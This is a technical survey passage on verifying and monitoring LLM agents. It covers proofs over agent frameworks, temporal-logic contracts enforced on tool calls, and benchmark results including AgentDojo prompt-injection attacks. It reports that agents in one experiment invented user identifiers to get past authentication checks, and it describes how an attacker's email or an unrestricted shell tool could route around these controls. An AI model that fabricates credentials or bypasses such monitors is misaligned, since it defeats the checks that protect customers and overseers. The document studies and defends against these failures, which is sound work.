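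Overconfidence is worse than underconfidence in a safety-critical system. Ruchkin and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far the product can overstate the probability that both assumptions hold. Under certain independence conditions, this limit is 0.25 even for perfectly calibrated monitors. Squaring the product gives a more conservative estimate. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the overconfidence but increased the average gap from 0.107 to 0.239. For the car, it hardly reduced the overconfidence.

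The safety proof shows that the system is safe if the assumptions hold, so a combined monitor that does not overstate the probability of the assumptions does not overstate the probability of safety either. Low confidence in the assumptions, however, predicts danger only if the system usually fails when an assumption is false, and the proof does not show this. For example, a person who moves around in the rubble violates the rescue robot's assumption that the human stays still, but the robot may find them anyway.

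## Using the method when a language model makes the decisions

Many newer agents use a large language model instead of plans written in a language such as Gwendolen. The model reads a text containing the task and everything that has happened so far, then generates the next step. If that step is a tool call, such as a request to issue a refund, ordinary software called the agent framework carries it out and adds the result to the text. Only part of the five-step method applies to these agents.

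### What is missing

AJPF checks whether an agent believes something by querying the agent's stored beliefs and rules, and a language model has neither. An engineer could ask the model whether the customer has logged in, but the answer is only another output, which the next tool call may contradict. The model's input may also contain both a customer's claim to have logged in and a failed login result, with no inference procedure to decide between them.

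A language model also has no plan library. AJPF can enumerate a Gwendolen agent's executions because the program chooses from a finite list of plans. The model instead computes its output from numerical weights, usually with some randomness, and a small change in the wording of its input can alter the result.

The inputs are free-form text, so nobody can list them all the way Dennis and colleagues listed the satellite's 31 percepts. Some of that text may come from an attacker. For example, an email the agent reads can contain instructions to send money elsewhere, an attack known as prompt injection.

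The requirement that an agent never acts against its beliefs therefore has no direct counterpart. Engineers have to write requirements about the tool calls, arguments, results and any stored state that the framework records. For example, "the agent pays only if it believes the customer is authenticated" becomes "the framework executes a payment only if the identity service has confirmed the customer". The new requirement doesn't distinguish an agent that chose badly from one that had bad information.

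| Step of the method | With a language model |
|---|---|
| List the inputs and outputs | The tool calls can be listed, but the text inputs can't |
| Model-check the agent | Check the surrounding program, and let the language model output anything |
| Add assumptions and deduce | Unchanged, but assumptions about the language model itself are hard to support |
| Repeat after a change | A new language model needs no new proof, but a new tool does |
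| Combine several agents | Possible in principle, with little work so far |

### A language model that may output anything

In an AJPF check, the agent program is fixed and the environment can supply any percepts. Checking the program around a language model reverses these roles by fixing that program and letting the model request any tool call. The same over-approximation argument applies, since the proof covers any request the real model makes.

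Suppose an agent can log a customer in, make a payment or write a reply. The framework handles its requests as follows:

```
authenticated := false; paid := false
repeat:
    request := any of log_in, pay, reply
    if request = log_in and the identity service confirms:
        authenticated := true
    if request = pay and authenticated:
        execute the payment; paid := true
```

The program has three reachable states:

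| State | After `log_in` | After `pay` | After `reply` |
|---|---|---|---|
| not authenticated, not paid | authenticated if the service confirms | no change | no change |
| authenticated, not paid | no change | authenticated, paid | no change |
| authenticated, paid | no change | no change | no change |

The safety property is □(paid ⇒ authenticated). It holds because no request leads to a state that is paid but not authenticated. The proof covers runs of any length and any language model, even one following an attacker's instructions.

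The property ◇paid fails because the language model may choose `reply` forever and stay in the first state. An engineer could assume that the model eventually logs the customer in and requests the payment, but that would assume most of what "completes the task" means. The engineer can estimate how often the model does this by testing it. The engineer can still prove that the framework forwards every permitted payment request, and that every session ends if the framework limits the number of steps, but neither result implies that the customer's bill gets paid.

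This affects many published requirements. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) defines 31 temporal properties for systems of such agents, sorted into liveness, safety, completeness and fairness. Whenever progress depends on a language model's output, a proof of liveness needs an assumption about that output.

The payment example also has a gap, because its single `authenticated` flag lets the language model log in one customer and then pay from another's account. The property should name the customer, □(paid(c) ⇒ authenticated(c)), and the framework should take c from the login session, not from the payment request. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks.

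#### A verified framework

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply this approach to PocketFlow, a small agent framework. They declare the language model in Dafny as a method without a body, so the verifier must account for every action the model could return. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps.

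The proof first shows that an abstract state machine satisfies the policy for every sequence of actions. It then shows that every step of a more detailed model of the framework matches a step of the abstract machine in a way that preserves the policy. Dafny checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

The result assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If one approved tool runs arbitrary shell commands, the language model could use it to make a payment without calling `pay`. The policy would still hold but would no longer protect the customer. The proof also does not cover concurrency, timing or faults in the operating system.

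The researchers had language models write the specifications, which led to a familiar error in some runs. The specification never wrote to a field that its safety condition referred to, so the condition was trivially true. The specification still passed Dafny and three separate quality checks. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety condition refers to something that can occur.

### Proof before deployment and enforcement during operation

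In the payment example, the test `if request = pay and authenticated` enforces the rule while the system runs. The proof shows in advance that this test works for every possible request. Many published systems provide only a runtime test or only a proof, and some provide neither.

*Agentproof* (2026) checks agents before deployment. It extracts the workflow graph that a developer defined in one of four common frameworks and checks it against safety policies written in temporal logic. Of 18 workflows, 5 had structural defects such as dead ends, and 10 lacked a required step for human approval. Graphs with 5,000 nodes took less than a second to check. The method needs a graph defined in advance, so it can't check steps that a language model generates during a task.

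*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces rules while the agent is running. A rule might require one tool call to come before another. As the language model generates a call, a logic solver steers it towards one that satisfies the rules. The paper reports that Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task utility from 66.1% to 70.6%.

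Enforcement that only blocks actions can have a much worse effect on the task. In the experiment with invented identifiers, the monitor intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The experiment used two open-weight language models, and nobody has replicated its figures. It still illustrates why the safety proof in the payment example does not establish that the task will be completed.

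Where proof is not possible, *AgentGuard* (2025) estimates quantities such as the probability that an agent will fail. It learns a probabilistic model from the agent's observed inputs and outputs, then uses that model to calculate the estimates while the agent runs. The estimates may stop being valid when the language model or its tasks change.

#### Temporal specifications in separate parts

The survey names two systems as examples of compositional specification, in which engineers write and check the rules for different concerns separately. One is Agentproof. *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes the other. The second system provides 23 temporal templates for memory, tool calls, requests to external services and human approval, and treats the language model as an unconstrained component of a finite-state machine.

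Some of the templates need correcting before use. One is meant to ensure that a human confirms critical actions:

□(critical_action ⇒ ◇<sub>[1,k]</sub> human_confirm).

This formula requires confirmation within k steps after the action, so it allows the agent to transfer the money before asking. Another template forbids deceptive replies, but a record of tool calls cannot show whether a reply is deceptive.

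The experiments check recorded runs of 15 scenarios, although the paper's title mentions model checking. Analysing complete recordings was 86.67% accurate and checking simple conditions on individual actions was 80% accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. A variant that used assume-guarantee reasoning was 26.67% accurate and missed 73% of the violations. These figures measure a detector, and a sound proof cannot miss a violation of the property it proves, so they are poor evidence for or against composing proofs.

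#### How far model checking has been scaled

According to a survey by Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the 38 studies they reviewed had model-checked an agent on tasks as long as those in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems that can take hundreds of actions. The number of states grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The survey covers work found by the end of May 2026, and a later check found 11 relevant studies it had missed.

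This limit applies to methods that build a formal model of the agent's plan. The payment proof avoids it because the framework has three states no matter how long the session lasts. Each of Agentproof's 5,000 nodes is a point in a fixed workflow that an agent may pass through many times, so the node count is not comparable to this limit.

### Contracts over tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) presents ContrAgent, the most detailed use of assume-guarantee contracts for these agents. ContrAgent enforces the contracts and can also score recorded runs.

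A contract consists of a set of predicates V, an assumption A and a guarantee G. The predicates are tests that a program can decide without a language model. Some concern the agent's own actions, such as whether it calls a given tool, with what arguments and how often. Others concern its environment, such as what a tool returned or which permissions the user has. The assumption may use only predicates about the environment.

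Both formulas use linear temporal logic over finite runs, so ◇p means that p happens before the session ends. For the payment agent, the guarantee could be

¬Call(pay) W OutHas(log_in, "confirmed"),

which forbids payment until a login result contains the word "confirmed". The published example for refunds is weaker. It requires the agent to *call* the policy check before issuing a refund, so a refund after a failed check would satisfy it.

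ContrAgent translates each formula into a finite automaton that advances with every action. Running totals, such as the number of refunds, are kept outside the automaton, which stays finite as a result. At any moment a contract has one of three values:

- FAIL: the agent can no longer satisfy the guarantee, and the assumption has not been permanently broken.
- IDLE: the environment has permanently broken the assumption, so the guarantee does not apply.
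- ACTIVE: neither has happened.

The monitor evaluates a proposed call before the tool runs. If the refund limit is $42 and the agent proposes refunding $50, the call would violate the contract, so the monitor blocks it and sends the agent the reason. Before monitoring begins, ContrAgent tests whether all the contracts can be satisfied together, which is similar to testing for contradictory premises in a deduction.

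#### Promises about later actions

Blocking works for safety guarantees because a particular call breaks them. If a contract instead requires a confirmation message after every refund, it stays ACTIVE after the agent issues a refund, because the message may still come. The monitor reminds the agent at the end of the session. If no message follows, the contract fails, but the refund has already gone out.

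Because every session ends, the monitor can reach a verdict on such a promise, but only afterwards. A stricter contract can require the confirmation to be the next action. The monitor can then block any other action, but it still cannot make the language model send the confirmation.

#### The four benchmarks

SOPBench tests live enforcement of written procedures in seven customer-service domains, with 40 tasks in each. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

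| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker language model, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, compared with 45% for the prompt alone, but its completion rate fell from 90% to 68%. This fits the payment example, where safety depends on the framework and completion depends on the language model. In recorded SOPBench runs from 23 language models, the contracts detected about 75% of the unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute almost all the misses to rules that the contracts did not cover.

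The other three benchmarks use recordings:

- **AgentDojo** contains prompt-injection attacks. Across 22 language models, the contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Contracts learned from the attacks themselves reduced it to 1.7%, but the researchers tested them on those same attacks. Most of the missed attacks involved no malicious tool call. A replay also can't show what an agent would have tried after being blocked.
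- **R-Judge** contains 571 records of safe and unsafe behaviour. With contracts based on the benchmark's own list of risks, 97.0% of ContrAgent's alarms were correct, and it found 87.0% of the unsafe records.
- **τ²-bench** normally scores only the final result of a customer-service task. Depending on the domain, Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, but on none of them without breaking a rule. One rule, against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, accounts for much of this. Without it, the figures for the three domains are 59%, 26% and 19%.

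These results measure how well particular contracts cover particular tasks, but they don't prove that the monitor is correct or that every tool call passes through it. Proving both would take an argument like Moon and Varshney's that includes the monitor in the verified framework. As in Safe-ROS, the proof would then cover a small supervisor rather than the component it supervises.

The contracts must also match the meaning of the written policy. Xiao and colleagues drafted them with a language model and had people inspect them. Inspection matters because a well-formed translation can still be wrong. On one benchmark in the survey, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations into a formal planning language were syntactically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning.

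### Contracts between agents

ContrAgent checks each contract separately, and Xiao and colleagues leave composition across agents to future work. They expect the division between agent and environment predicates to help, because one agent's actions are part of another's environment.

Suppose an identity agent logs customers in and a payment agent pays their bills. The payment agent's contract assumes that the identity agent reports a login only after the service has confirmed it. The identity agent's contract guarantees this, and a monitor on that agent blocks any report of an unconfirmed login. Since the guarantee is a safety property, a verified monitor would establish it whatever the identity agent's language model produced. The combined proof would also need to assume that messages arrive unaltered, and it could not establish that the identity agent ever sends a report.

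Agents that run at the same time can also interfere with each other. One agent might log the customer out after the other has checked the login but before the other pays. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) addresses such problems with formally verified detectors that examine records of the agents' operations. The two multi-agent studies in the survey's main set avoid the issue by representing the whole system as a single automaton, but this gives up the savings that checking agents separately was meant to provide.
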